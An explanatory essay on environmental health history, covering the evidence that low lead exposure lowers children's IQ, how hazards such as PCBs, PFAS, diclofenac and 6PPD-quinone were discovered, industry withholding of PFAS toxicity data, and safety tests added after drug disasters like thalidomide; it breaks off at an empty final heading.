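Settle and Patterson (1980) reported in *Lead in Albacore* that canned tuna contained 10,000 times as much lead as the fish would naturally contain. Nobody had noticed for decades, because other laboratories contaminated their samples and so overestimated the lead in fresh fish. Settle and Patterson estimated that prehistoric diets contained less than 0.002 parts of lead per million, about a fifth of Patterson's figure from the 1960s. They warned that the supposedly lead-free controls in laboratory experiments on cells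 also contained far more lead than is natural, so biologists had never seen how a cell works without it.

In 1992 Russell Flegal and Donald Smith estimated the preindustrial level of lead in blood at 0.016 µg/dL, about a sixteenth of Patterson's first estimate. The current American reference value for children, 3.5 µg/dL, is more than 200 times higher. Even in remote places, the lowest levels reported in living people were at least 50 times the preindustrial estimate. Scientists studying lead's effects on children therefore had no unexposed group, and could only compare children who had more lead with children who had less.

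## How was the harm of low lead doses established, and how large was it?

Doctors could recognise lead poisoning in a child from stomach pain, clumsiness or changes in behaviour. These signs typically appear at blood lead levels of 60 µg/dL or more, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. To find out whether lower levels did harm, researchers had to test children who seemed healthy.

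### What lead does in the brain

A lead ion has the same electric charge as a calcium ion and is similar in size, so it fits many of the sites on proteins where calcium normally binds. When an electrical signal reaches the end of a nerve cell, calcium flows in and triggers the release of a chemical that carries the signal to the next cell. Lead blocks some of the channels through which calcium enters, so a signal releases less of this chemical. Lead also causes some release when there is no signal, and it interferes with enzymes and receptors that strengthen the connections between nerve cells that a child uses often.

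A young child's brain is still forming these connections, and children absorb four to five times as much environmental lead as adults, according to the review *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*. It is less clear which of these effects lowers intelligence. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, considered several mechanisms plausible but could not link their results to any one of them.

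Most IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a child who scores 100 instead of 104 because of lead seems ordinary, and no parent or doctor knows what the score would otherwise have been. Across a population, however, effects of this size are significant. If the average falls from 100 to 95, the share of children below 70, roughly the range of intellectual disability, rises from 2.3 to 4.8 percent. Many studies of pollutants called effects of this size "clinically insignificant", as Holtcamp (2012) notes in *Brain Tax*.

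A study also needs many children because they vary so much. It needs about 220 in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between them.

### Needleman's study of baby teeth

An early study compared children who lived near a large lead smelter. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) reports that 46 children without symptoms, whose blood lead averaged 48 µg/dL, did worse on the non-verbal part of an IQ test than 78 similar children who averaged 27 µg/dL. Even the second group's average was nearly eight times today's reference value.

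Herbert Needleman, the paediatrician who later criticised Kehoe's comparison groups, wanted to study ordinary schoolchildren. As a medical student he had worked for a summer as a labourer at Du Pont's Deepwater plant, where he saw older workers made slow and remote by tetraethyl lead. Later, at a health centre in Philadelphia, he met a teenager who struggled with words, and wondered how many of the centre's patients had undiagnosed lead poisoning. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes how he tried to find out.

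A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, and Needleman needed to know how much lead a child had taken in years earlier. Bone stores lead, but he could not take bone samples from healthy children, so he used baby teeth, which also store lead and fall out naturally. In 1972 he reported that teeth from children in inner-city Philadelphia contained an average of 51 parts per million of lead, compared with 11 in teeth from the suburbs.

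Between 1975 and 1978 his team collected teeth from more than 2,100 first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts. It then compared 58 children whose teeth had the most lead with 100 whose teeth had the least. Each child took 12 tests, and teachers answered 11 questions about each child's behaviour in class, such as whether the child could follow a sequence of directions. The high-lead children scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test, and teachers rated them worse on nine of the 11 questions. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) reports that none of 39 other variables explained the differences. Earlier blood tests on some of the high-lead children had shown an average of about 35 µg/dL of lead, less than half of Kehoe's threshold.

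The study had two weaknesses that better statistics could not remove. It compared only the children with the most and the least lead, so it could not show how the loss grew with the dose. It also tested the children after the exposure, so it could not rule out that slower children took in more lead because they put more dust and paint in their mouths.

### The dispute over the study

Needleman's most persistent critic was Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University. She objected that he had left about 100 children out of his results and had not properly accounted for other influences on intelligence. Ernhart told Education Week (1992) that a group linked to the lead industry had given her about $60,000 a year in research money for about six years.

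EPA's scientific advisers examined similar charges in 1983 and recommended new analyses. Needleman and EPA's policy office each did one, and both confirmed the link between tooth lead and IQ. The charges came up again in 1990, when the US government sued three companies over lead pollution in Midvale, Utah. Needleman was to testify for the government, and Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, for the defence. Ernhart and Scarr spent two days with Needleman's computer printouts and wrote a report accusing him of unscientific behaviour, which a lawyer sent to the National Institutes of Health. Needleman's university, Pittsburgh, then began an inquiry.

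Needleman (1992) gives his side in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*. His accusers suspected he had excluded children after seeing their scores. He pointed to a line of code, repeated 24 times in the printouts, that selected children using rules about head injury, earlier lead poisoning and the language spoken at home. They also complained that he had not adjusted for age. He replied that IQ scores were already adjusted for age, but Ernhart thought this adjustment was not enough. Under questioning at a public hearing, Scarr agreed that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. In May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct.

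A federal review reached the same conclusion in 1994 but was more critical of Needleman. It found that he had misrepresented how he did the research and had published graphs that plotted the results incorrectly, and it told him to correct the record, as Sklaroff (1994) reported in *Health Column*.

Some of the criticism was therefore justified, whoever paid for it, but the errors did not create the result. Joel Schwartz, a scientist at EPA, reanalysed the data with the 100 missing children and other variables included, and the conclusion held. By then the case against lead no longer depended on Needleman's study. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences concluded from many studies that blood lead levels around 10 µg/dL are associated with poorer growth and poorer intellectual performance later, according to LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994).

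### Children followed from birth

The better studies recruited babies, measured their blood lead repeatedly and tested their intelligence years later. This established that lead exposure came before the test results, and it let investigators record the mother's IQ and the quality of the home. In Rochester, New York, investigators took blood from each child up to eight times between the ages of six months and six years. The examiner who then tested the children did not know their lead levels (Mead, 2008, *Testing Lead's Limits*).

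Bellinger and colleagues (1992) found that among children in Boston, each additional 10 µg/dL of blood lead at age two was associated with an IQ 5.8 points lower at age ten. Many of these children had well-educated mothers and stimulating homes, so poverty is an unlikely explanation. But the estimate was imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.9 points, and blood lead at other ages was not significantly associated with IQ.

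Lanphear and colleagues combined the Boston and Rochester data with data from five other cohorts, for a total of 1,333 children. The table gives typical blood lead levels (geometric means, in µg/dL) and average IQ.

| Cohort | Children | Peak blood lead | Blood lead near the IQ test | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 116 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 116 |
| Cincinnati | 221 | 17.9 | 7.5 | 87 |
| Cleveland | 160 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 87 |
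| Mexico City | 99 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 108 |
| Port Pirie, Australia | 324 | 27.0 | 13.0 | 106 |
| Rochester | 182 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 85 |
| Yugoslavia | 231 | 23.8 | 15.9 | 74 |

The analysis compared children within each city, because differences in families, schools and versions of the test would have made comparisons between cities misleading. Rochester, for example, had the least lead and one of the lowest average IQs, while Port Pirie had the highest peak lead levels and an average IQ 21 points higher than Rochester's. The analysis also adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, birth weight and a score for the home environment.

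These adjustments reduced the estimated effect of lead by about 40 percent, because children with more lead also tended to have other disadvantages. If the investigators measured those disadvantages imperfectly, some of the remaining effect may not be due to lead either. Stuart Pocock and colleagues gave a similar warning after reviewing 26 studies in 1994, as *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* recounts. The strongest answer to this concern comes from experiments on rodents and monkeys. Animals given lead also learn less well, and family background cannot explain the result because the experimenter decides which animals receive lead.

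### From 10 to 2 µg/dL

The pooled data fitted a curve better than a straight line:

IQ = constant − 2.70 × ln(blood lead)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the constant depends on the child's other circumstances. Compare two otherwise similar children, one with 10 µg/dL and the other with 2:

2.70 × (ln 10 − ln 2) = 2.70 × ln 5 ≈ 4.3 IQ points

The confidence interval for the slope gives a range of about 2.7 to 6.0 points for the estimated 4.3-point difference in IQ between children with 2 and 10 µg/dL. By the same formula, a child with 10 µg/dL scores only 3.0 points higher than one with 30, although the difference in lead is two and a half times as large. Each additional µg/dL lowers the score by an average of about 0.54 points between 2 and 10, and 0.15 between 10 and 30. The calculation compares children who grew up with different exposures, so it does not predict what happens when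 one child's lead level falls. A child who already has 10 µg/dL would not regain 4.3 points, because the damage appears to be permanent.

The logarithmic curve cannot hold down to zero, where it would imply an infinite loss. Between 2 µg/dL and the preindustrial level of 0.016, it would imply another 13 IQ points of loss, which no data support. Even 2 µg/dL is slightly below the range Lanphear and colleagues used for their main estimates, which began at 2.4.

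Critics suspected that the steeper slope at low levels was a statistical artefact. Blood lead has many low values and a few high ones, while IQ scores are distributed symmetrically, and two critics argued that any comparison of the two must therefore produce a curve. But *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* points out that straight lines fitted separately to children with low and high exposure also had different slopes. The slope was significantly steeper among the 103 children who had never reached 7.5 µg/dL than among the rest. With the cutoff at 10 µg/dL, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Of the 103 children, 69 came from Rochester, so the evidence for the steepest part of the curve came largely from one city. The overall result depended less on any one cohort, since leaving out any one of them kept the slope between 2.36 and 2.94.

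Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the analysis used blood lead measured near the time of the IQ test because that measure had the strongest link with IQ. Lanphear and colleagues answered in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that they had agreed on this rule in advance, when Ernhart was still a collaborator. The choice made little difference. The slope was 2.04 for blood lead in early childhood, 2.85 for the peak and 3.04 for the lifetime average.

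A new analysis supports the earlier estimate of the effect's size, but with more uncertainty. Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty*, combined 12 studies, including a reanalysis of the seven cohorts, and found a slope of 2.45, which implies a loss of 3.9 points between 2 and 10 µg/dL (confidence interval 1.7 to 6.1). They also report that an error in converting blood lead values affected one cohort in the 2005 analysis. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that small studies that found no effect were not published.

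Two of the 12 studies, one in Italy and one in Canada, found almost no effect in children with very little lead in their blood. The Canadian estimate looks suspicious because its standard error is at least ten times smaller than is normal for a study of 606 children. The estimate may be in different units. The Italian children had a median blood lead level of 1.3 µg/dL and differed little in exposure, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

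### How much of the lead came from gasoline?

Children took in lead from paint, pipes and food as well as from gasoline, so evidence that lead was harmful did not by itself show that leaded gasoline was responsible. EPA began to limit lead in gasoline in 1973, and the industry sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the limits in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* and ruled that EPA did not need a single decisive study. This was nearly the opposite of Kehoe's rule. New cars needed unleaded fuel in any case, because lead ruins catalytic converters.

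The federal government was running a national health survey while lead in gasoline was falling. According to LEAD Action News, the survey covered 27,801 people between 1976 and 1980, and a laboratory measured blood lead in 9,933 of them. The review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that nearly 80 percent of young children had blood lead levels above 10 µg/dL, and 99.8 percent had levels above 5.

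Joseph Annest and colleagues published the trend in 1983. Average blood lead had fallen 37 percent in four years, from about 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL. Over the same period, the lead in gasoline fell by half (Cry Wolf Project, 1983). Blood lead followed gasoline lead closely throughout the survey, in almost every group by age, sex, race, income and region, which made the parallel decline less likely to be a coincidence. Control samples, which the laboratory analysed without knowing what they were, showed no trend, so a change in laboratory practice did not explain the decline.

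If gasoline accounted for the whole decline, halving its lead removed 37 percent of the lead in blood, so gasoline must originally have supplied about three-quarters of that lead. In an experiment in Turin, suppliers changed the source of the lead in gasoline, and the isotopes in people's blood indicated a smaller share, about 30 percent. The American figure may include some decline from other sources, and the Italian figure was probably too low because lead from older gasoline was still present in soil and bones.

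The survey showed that regulating fuel could quickly lower the lead in almost everyone's blood. EPA had considered relaxing its limits in 1982, but in 1985 it ordered refiners to cut lead in leaded gasoline by about 90 percent, to 0.1 gram per gallon, by the start of 1986. American health officials also lowered the blood lead level they regarded as excessive, from 60 µg/dL before 1970 to 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991.

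Children's blood lead also fell in other countries as they phased out leaded gasoline. Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997, and the share of its children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8 percent that year to 25.7 percent in 1998, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

### How large was the total harm?

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 µg/dL of lead in their blood, compared with 14.9 for white children.

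McFarland and colleagues took children's blood lead levels from national surveys for 1976 onwards. No such surveys existed for 1940 to 1975, so they estimated those levels from annual sales of leaded gasoline, using the relationship between sales and blood lead after 1976. They then used the results of the 2005 pooled analysis to convert blood lead into lost IQ points.

Each step of the estimate adds uncertainty. The relationship between lead in gasoline and lead in blood may have been different in the 1950s, and the method probably misses some heavy exposure from paint and pipes. The published margins of error for the number of people exposed don't include the uncertainty about the effect on IQ. Across the 2005 confidence interval for the slope, the total loss ranges from about 500 million to 1.1 billion IQ points. The figure also covers lead from all sources, although later writers often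 attribute all of it to gasoline. The loss can't be seen directly in records of test scores, because average scores rose for most of the twentieth century, and the estimate is of how much higher they would have been without lead exposure.

The same team has since used its method to study lead's effects on mental illness and personality, as Duke Today reports in *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024). There is less evidence on how those effects vary with dose than there is for IQ.

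The largest worldwide estimate of lost intelligence comes from the World Bank economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, who calculated in 2023 that children under five had lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019. They also attributed 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke that year to lead. *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project, attributed only 0.90 million deaths to lead in 2019, up from 0.53 million in 1990.

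The two death estimates differ mainly because the lower one counted only the harm lead does by raising blood pressure. The higher one also counted other damage to the heart and arteries, using American studies that compared death rates among adults with more and less lead. In one national sample, adults with 20 to 29 µg/dL had a 39 percent higher death rate from circulatory disease, but another study found no link between blood lead and deaths of any kind, according to *A protocol for a systematic review of the effectiveness of interventions*. Adults with more lead also tend to be poorer and to smoke more, so the higher estimate depends on how well the studies adjusted for these differences. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure*, published in February 2026, reports that the project's later estimates are substantially higher than its earlier ones. The true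 number is probably in the millions or not far below, but nobody can yet say which estimate is closer.

### Where leaded fuel remains

Governments agreed at a 2002 summit in South Africa to phase out leaded gasoline for road vehicles. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the first sale in Dayton.

Small piston-engined aeroplanes still use leaded gasoline. Many have high-compression engines that knock on ordinary fuel, and the most common aviation gasoline contains up to about 2 grams of lead per gallon, roughly as much as American car gasoline did in the early 1970s. In October 2023 EPA formally found that this lead endangers public health. American regulators and the aviation industry aim to end the use of leaded aviation gasoline by the end of 2030.

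## Are unmeasured harms usually found by accident?

The evidence that unmeasured harms are found mostly by luck is mixed. James Lovelock was studying haze, Clair Patterson was dating rocks, and British researchers at Halley Bay were measuring ozone to follow the movement of air when they came across pollution or damage that they had not set out to find. Herbert Needleman, however, set out to learn whether ordinary amounts of lead harmed children. Of four other discoveries, two began with a signal that a chemist could not explain and two with dead animals.

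### Chemists who met an unexpected signal

In the mid-1960s Sören Jensen, a chemist at the University of Stockholm, was measuring the insecticide DDT in samples from Swedish wildlife. He used gas chromatography, which separates the compounds in a vaporised mixture so that each appears as its own peak on a chart. Some peaks came from unknown substances. According to Stockholm University's *In Memoriam*, he used a mass spectrometer to identify them as polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of widely used industrial chemicals. By December 1966 he had found PCBs in some 200 pike, in a dead eagle, and in hair from himself, his wife and their five-month-old daughter, according to New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966).

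Jensen used the electron capture detector, which Lovelock had invented. Chemists had already used it to confirm that DDT was almost everywhere, according to *Avoiding the Next Silent Spring*. The detector responds to many chlorine compounds, so a chemist looking for DDT could also find PCBs. Jensen's discovery of PCBs was a fairly small accident, since he was already looking for another chlorine compound in wildlife.

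Donald Taves, a physician at the University of Rochester, found synthetic fluorine compounds in human blood because of a disagreement about fluoridated drinking water. He wanted to study how fluoridated water affected people with kidney disease, so he needed to measure fluoride in blood accurately. Leon Singer and Wallace Armstrong of the University of Minnesota had found no difference in blood fluoride between people in cities with and without fluoridated water. Taves doubted this, because people who swallow more fluoride should have more of it in their blood.

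*The Discovery and Analysis of PFAS ('Forever Chemicals') in Human Blood* (Travis, 2024) describes the dispute as it unfolded in *Nature*. In 1966 Taves reported that the accepted value for blood fluoride was about ten times too high. Singer and Armstrong replied that two very different methods had given them similar results. One of the methods was faulty, but Taves could find nothing wrong with the other, in which they burned the sample to ash before measuring the fluoride.

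In 1968 he worked out why the results differed. Blood contained a little ordinary fluoride, which his method measured, and a larger amount of fluorine in a form that only burning released. In his own blood, this second form made up 80 to 90 percent of the total. Fluorine held that tightly had to be part of a large, stable molecule, and he suggested a fluorocarbon. Singer and Armstrong had apparently been measuring it since 1959 without recognising it.

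Taves's student Warren Guy and the chemist Wallace Brey helped him find out how common the substance was. Guy, Taves and Brey (1975), in *Organic Fluorocompounds in Human Plasma*, measured the fluorine in blood plasma from 106 people in five American cities, before and after burning the plasma. They found organic fluorine, the form bound to carbon, in 104 of the 106 samples. Its level did not rise with the amount of fluoride in the local water, as the level of ordinary fluoride did. Earlier tests had detected no organic fluorine in 11 kinds of animals, including cows, pigs and rabbits, so the source was probably something people used.

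The team also checked for contamination, much as Patterson had. At most about 5 percent of the organic fluorine in human plasma could have come from the blood bags, and cow plasma put through the same purification did not show the main peak seen in human plasma. The team extracted enough of the substance from 20 litres of human plasma to examine its structure. The substance resembled perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), one of a family of compounds that manufacturers used to make fabric and leather repel water and oil. A computer search of the scientific literature found nothing about how toxic such compounds were.

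Jensen and Taves had found industrial chemicals in people's bodies, but neither had found an injury. PFOA is one of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), often called "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, date the public evidence that PFOA harms people to 2011, 43 years after Taves's discovery. That year, a court-mandated panel began to report links between PFOA and kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other conditions.

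### Investigators who started with dead animals

The white-backed vulture was once among the most common birds of prey in the Indian subcontinent. Its numbers began to fall in the 1990s and eventually dropped by more than 95 percent. Conservationists first suspected a new bird disease, according to Science News' *Vanishing Vultures*.

*Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) reports on an examination of 259 dead vultures. In 85 percent, uric acid deposits covered the internal organs, a sign of kidney failure. The investigators tested the freshest bodies for viruses, toxic metals and pesticides, and found nothing that explained the deaths. Because the vultures ate mostly dead livestock, the investigators then asked 74 veterinarians and drug sellers which livestock drugs were both toxic to kidneys and absorbed when swallowed.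 Only the painkiller diclofenac met both conditions.

The investigators found diclofenac in the kidneys of all 25 vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of 13 others. This result could also have meant that failing kidneys were slow to clear a harmless drug, so the investigators fed 20 captive vultures meat from buffalo or goats that had received diclofenac. Thirteen died of kidney failure, including all ten that got the highest doses, while six vultures that ate untreated meat stayed healthy.

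Later that year, *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) extended the finding to dead birds from India and Nepal. India, Nepal and Pakistan banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, when only a tiny fraction of the vultures remained.

The other deaths were in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, where coho salmon swim up streams to spawn. From the 1990s, observers documented adult coho dying in urban streams after rainstorms, before they could reproduce. People had restored the physical habitat in many of these streams, according to *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon*. Researchers linked the deaths first to traffic and then to chemicals that water washes out of tyre particles.

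*A ubiquitous tire rubber–derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for the chemical responsible. The team soaked particles from nine tyres in water. The liquid killed nearly all the young coho exposed to it, but it contained more than 2,000 detectable chemical features. The team separated it into parts, tested each part on fish, and separated the lethal part again. This took more than two years. At one stage the team identified 11 chemicals in a lethal part and tested them on coho, but none killed the fish.

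The team then separated the lethal mixture in three ways and compared the results. Only seven features appeared in the lethal part every time, and most of the signal came from one compound with the formula C18H22N2O2. It matched nothing in the chemical databases. In King County's *Salmon deaths in urban streams linked to tires*, Zhenyu Tian describes suddenly realising that the lethal chemical might be related to a tyre ingredient rather than an ingredient itself. The team searched for ingredients with a similar formula and found 6PPD (C18H24N2). Manufacturers add it to tyres because it reacts with ozone before the ozone can damage the rubber.

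When the team exposed 6PPD to ozone, the reaction produced the unknown compound, now called 6PPD-quinone, which killed young coho within five hours. The team also re-examined stored extracts from earlier water samples and found the compound in all 16 samples of road runoff from the Seattle region, at 0.8 to 19 micrograms per litre. The concentration that kills half the fish was first estimated at 0.79 micrograms per litre. Better measurements later reduced it to 0.095, according to *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon*. The early runoff figures may need a similar correction, in which case the comparison between runoff and lethal concentrations still holds.

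Routine tests on fish would probably have missed this harm. Zebrafish and fathead minnows, which laboratories commonly use, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to 6PPD-quinone than coho, according to Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026) in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*. They also point out that vultures can't tolerate doses of diclofenac that other animals can.

Each team found its chemical deliberately, by starting with a known harm and testing possible causes until one reproduced it. Luck mattered more when people first noticed the harm, because the victims were large, familiar animals that died quickly and where people could see them.

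### What helped the discoverers

Jensen and Tian's team had instruments that recorded more than they were looking for. Jensen needed only to measure DDT, but his charts also showed PCBs. In the salmon study, the mass spectrometer Tian's team used recorded thousands of features, including one from a compound that no database contained. In the vulture study, however, the investigators set their mass spectrometer to detect diclofenac, so it could confirm their suspicion but not prompt it. They came to suspect diclofenac by asking what drugs the birds might be eating.

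Stored material also helped. Guy and colleagues got their plasma from blood banks, and Oaks and colleagues could test the kidneys of birds that had died up to two years earlier. The salmon team could look for 6PPD-quinone in stored extracts from storms that had passed before anyone knew the chemical existed, including three during which observers had seen coho die.

The discoverers also needed time to pursue a result that did not fit. In 1959 Taves applied to study fluoride at Rochester, but the department head never replied. He studied bone instead, and returned to fluoride when he became an assistant professor in 1963. Publication then helped him, because Singer and Armstrong publicly defended their results and he had to explain why a sound method gave such a high value.

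These advantages do not guarantee a discovery. Singer and Armstrong had a method that released the hidden fluorine, access to human blood and the freedom to publish, and they still mistook the fluorine for ordinary fluoride. Other scientists with good instruments and stored samples have presumably ignored strange peaks, but histories of discovery rarely mention them.

### Harms that manufacturers had already measured

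In August 1975 Guy telephoned 3M, a major manufacturer of PFAS, to ask whether the compound in blood could come from its products. "We plead ignorance," a 3M employee wrote in his record of the call. But the company investigated, and by November its chemist Richard Newmark had compared the team's data with 3M's own compounds and found a match with perfluorooctane sulfonic acid (PFOS), a close relative of PFOA. The match explained the one large discrepancy between the blood sample and PFOA. 3M did not tell Guy and Taves, and in 1977 Guy was still describing the main compound as PFOA. In 1976 3M also tested its own staff and found 50 to 1,000 times the normal level of organic fluorine in their blood.

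3M made some of its research public. According to Travis, its chemists began in 1978 to publish their methods for measuring PFAS. In 1980 its medical director reported high levels in workers' blood and concluded that they caused no ill health.

The companies disclosed much less about toxicity. Gaber and colleagues compared 39 internal documents from 3M and DuPont, dated 1961 to 2006, with the published research. By 1970 DuPont had evidence that PFOA was "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1981 DuPont recorded that two of eight babies born to exposed workers had eye defects. It moved women away from the chemical but told employees that it knew of no evidence that PFOA had caused birth defects at the company. Eight births are far too few to show that PFOA was the cause, but they were a good reason for a larger study. Outside scientists could not propose one because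 they did not know about the births.

*Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean, 2018) describes a similar delay in recognizing harm to the immune system. In 1978 a study for industry found damage to the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes of monkeys that received PFOA. The full report did not reach the US Environmental Protection Agency until 2000. Even then, researchers who began to study PFAS and immunity overlooked it, as did the agency in its 2009 health advisories. In 2012 Grandjean and colleagues reported that children with twice the exposure to PFOS and PFOA had up to 50 percent fewer antibodies after routine vaccinations.

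A lawyer who had sued DuPont obtained the 39 documents through litigation, so they are not a representative sample of what the companies wrote. They still show that some findings existed decades before the public could read about them.

The internal documents also weaken the claim that accidents find most unmeasured harms. Published research on PFAS in blood begins with Taves's argument about fluoride, but the internal documents show that DuPont was deliberately running toxicity tests as early as 1961. If companies keep deliberate findings private, a history based on publications will overstate how often harms are found by accident. In the terms used for lead and CFCs, these harms were measured, but the people who had the results did not share them.

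### How many harms has nobody found?

Nobody appears to have counted how each hazard on a full list of recognised environmental hazards was discovered. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci come closest, comparing four cases that span more than 70 years: diclofenac, 6PPD-quinone, the pesticides that killed birds of prey from the late 1940s, and tributyltin, a ship paint ingredient that made female sea snails grow male organs and become sterile. Existing tests had not predicted the damage in any of the four. Only the tributyltin case began with what the reviewers call a serendipitous discovery, but they chose the cases for their lessons, so one in four is not an estimate of how often accidents reveal harm.

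The larger problem is that any such list contains only harms that somebody found. Suppose that 100 chemicals do serious damage, and that 10 of them kill animals people watch while 90 have effects that are hard to see. If people discover nine of the 10 obvious harms and nine of the 90 hidden ones, conspicuous deaths will make up half of the known cases but only a tenth of all cases. The other 82 harms will not appear on the list. Real lists are biased in the same way. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci argue that people usually notice chemical damage to wildlife only when it is severe, widespread and in a species they care about. Most species have not been named, so one could disappear without anyone noticing.

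About 350,000 chemicals are registered worldwide, and scientists have conclusively shown that relatively few of them harm wildlife. The two reviewers call it "untenable" to conclude that the rest are harmless. They are right, because nobody has looked for most of the possible effects. For the same reason, we can't say how many of the rest do harm, or whether the next discovery is more likely to come from an odd peak on a chart or from a dead bird.

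## Does adding a test after each surprise prevent the next one?

When a product causes a harm that nobody tested for, regulators usually add a test for it. These tests have often stopped the same harm from happening again, but they have done less to prevent different harms. Some substitutes that passed them had other faults.

### How the list of tests grew

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical also used in antifreeze. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company began production at once. The solvent was poisonous, and 105 patients died, according to *Elixirs, diluents*. The law did not then require toxicity tests. Congress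 had stalled over a new drug law, and the deaths hastened its passage, according to FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). From 1938, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

The table lists this case and five later ones. The delay is the time from the first strong evidence of harm to the first official requirement or guideline for the missing test.

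| Product | Harm | Missing endpoint | Test added | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide | 105 deaths | Poisoning of any kind | Proof of safety before sale (1938) | Under 1 year |
| Thalidomide | About 10,000 children with malformed limbs | Damage to the fetus | Studies in pregnant animals of two species (1966) | 5 years |
| Diethylstilbestrol (DES) | Cancer in patients' daughters | Hormonal effects that appear years later | Hormone screening of pesticides (US law of 1996) | 25 years |
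| Lead | Lower IQ in children | Learning and behaviour after early exposure | Developmental neurotoxicity study (1991) | 12 years |
| Terfenadine | Fatal heart rhythms | Slow electrical recovery of the heart | Heart channel and heart tracing tests (2005) | 15 years |
| TGN1412 | Six volunteers in intensive care | Overreaction of human immune cells | Human cell tests and lower first doses (2007) | 1 year |

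The delay was shortest where people fell ill soon after taking a known product. It was longer for DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, which caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters in their teens and twenties. Doctors linked the cancer to the drug in 1971. Congress ordered hormone screening only after biologists had also reported hormonal damage in wildlife, and EPA sent companies its first test orders in 2009.

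A test can also have a guideline and still not be used on most products. In a developmental neurotoxicity study, investigators give a substance to pregnant rats and measure the pups' activity, startle response, learning and memory. The study is slow and expensive, and regulators generally ask for it only when other results give them reason to worry.

### Why mice did not react to thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for nausea. It had caused an estimated 10,000 cases of missing or shortened limbs by the time companies withdrew it in 1961, according to the review *Beyond Body Weight*. The law did not require tests on pregnant animals, and the German manufacturer is not known to have done any before selling the drug.

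Tests of thalidomide on pregnant mice would probably have been reassuring. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice did not develop the typical malformations even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas 0.5 is enough to cause them in humans. A safety margin would not have helped, because dividing the mouse dose by the usual factor of 100 gives 40 milligrams per kilogram, 80 times the harmful human dose.

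Biologists began to understand the difference in 2010, when a Japanese team showed that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon. Cereblon helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. With thalidomide attached, it marks proteins it would normally leave alone. One of them is SALL4, which controls genes that a growing limb needs. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar malformations.

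Rodent cereblon differs from the human protein at two places in the region where thalidomide binds, and these differences interfere with the drug's effect, according to *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4*. One of them is at position 388, where humans, rabbits and the sensitive monkeys have the amino acid valine and rodents have the slightly larger isoleucine. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* adds that rodent SALL4 also differs from the human version, so mice have two separate protections against the drug.

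How closely an animal is related to humans is therefore a poor guide to how it will react to thalidomide. The greater bush baby, a small primate, has the same isoleucine as a mouse and seems to be resistant, although the original experiment used only four animals. Rabbits are sensitive. The isoleucine doesn't fully explain resistance, because zebrafish and chickens also have it and thalidomide deforms their fins and limbs.

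Regulators now ask for reproductive tests in two species, typically a rodent and a non-rodent, often a rabbit, so a drug is less likely to pass because of one animal's peculiarity. *Beyond Body Weight* goes further and recommends choosing species according to how the drug works. That is sound advice when the mechanism is known, but nobody knew thalidomide's until half a century after the disaster.

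### The heart rhythm test and its false alarms

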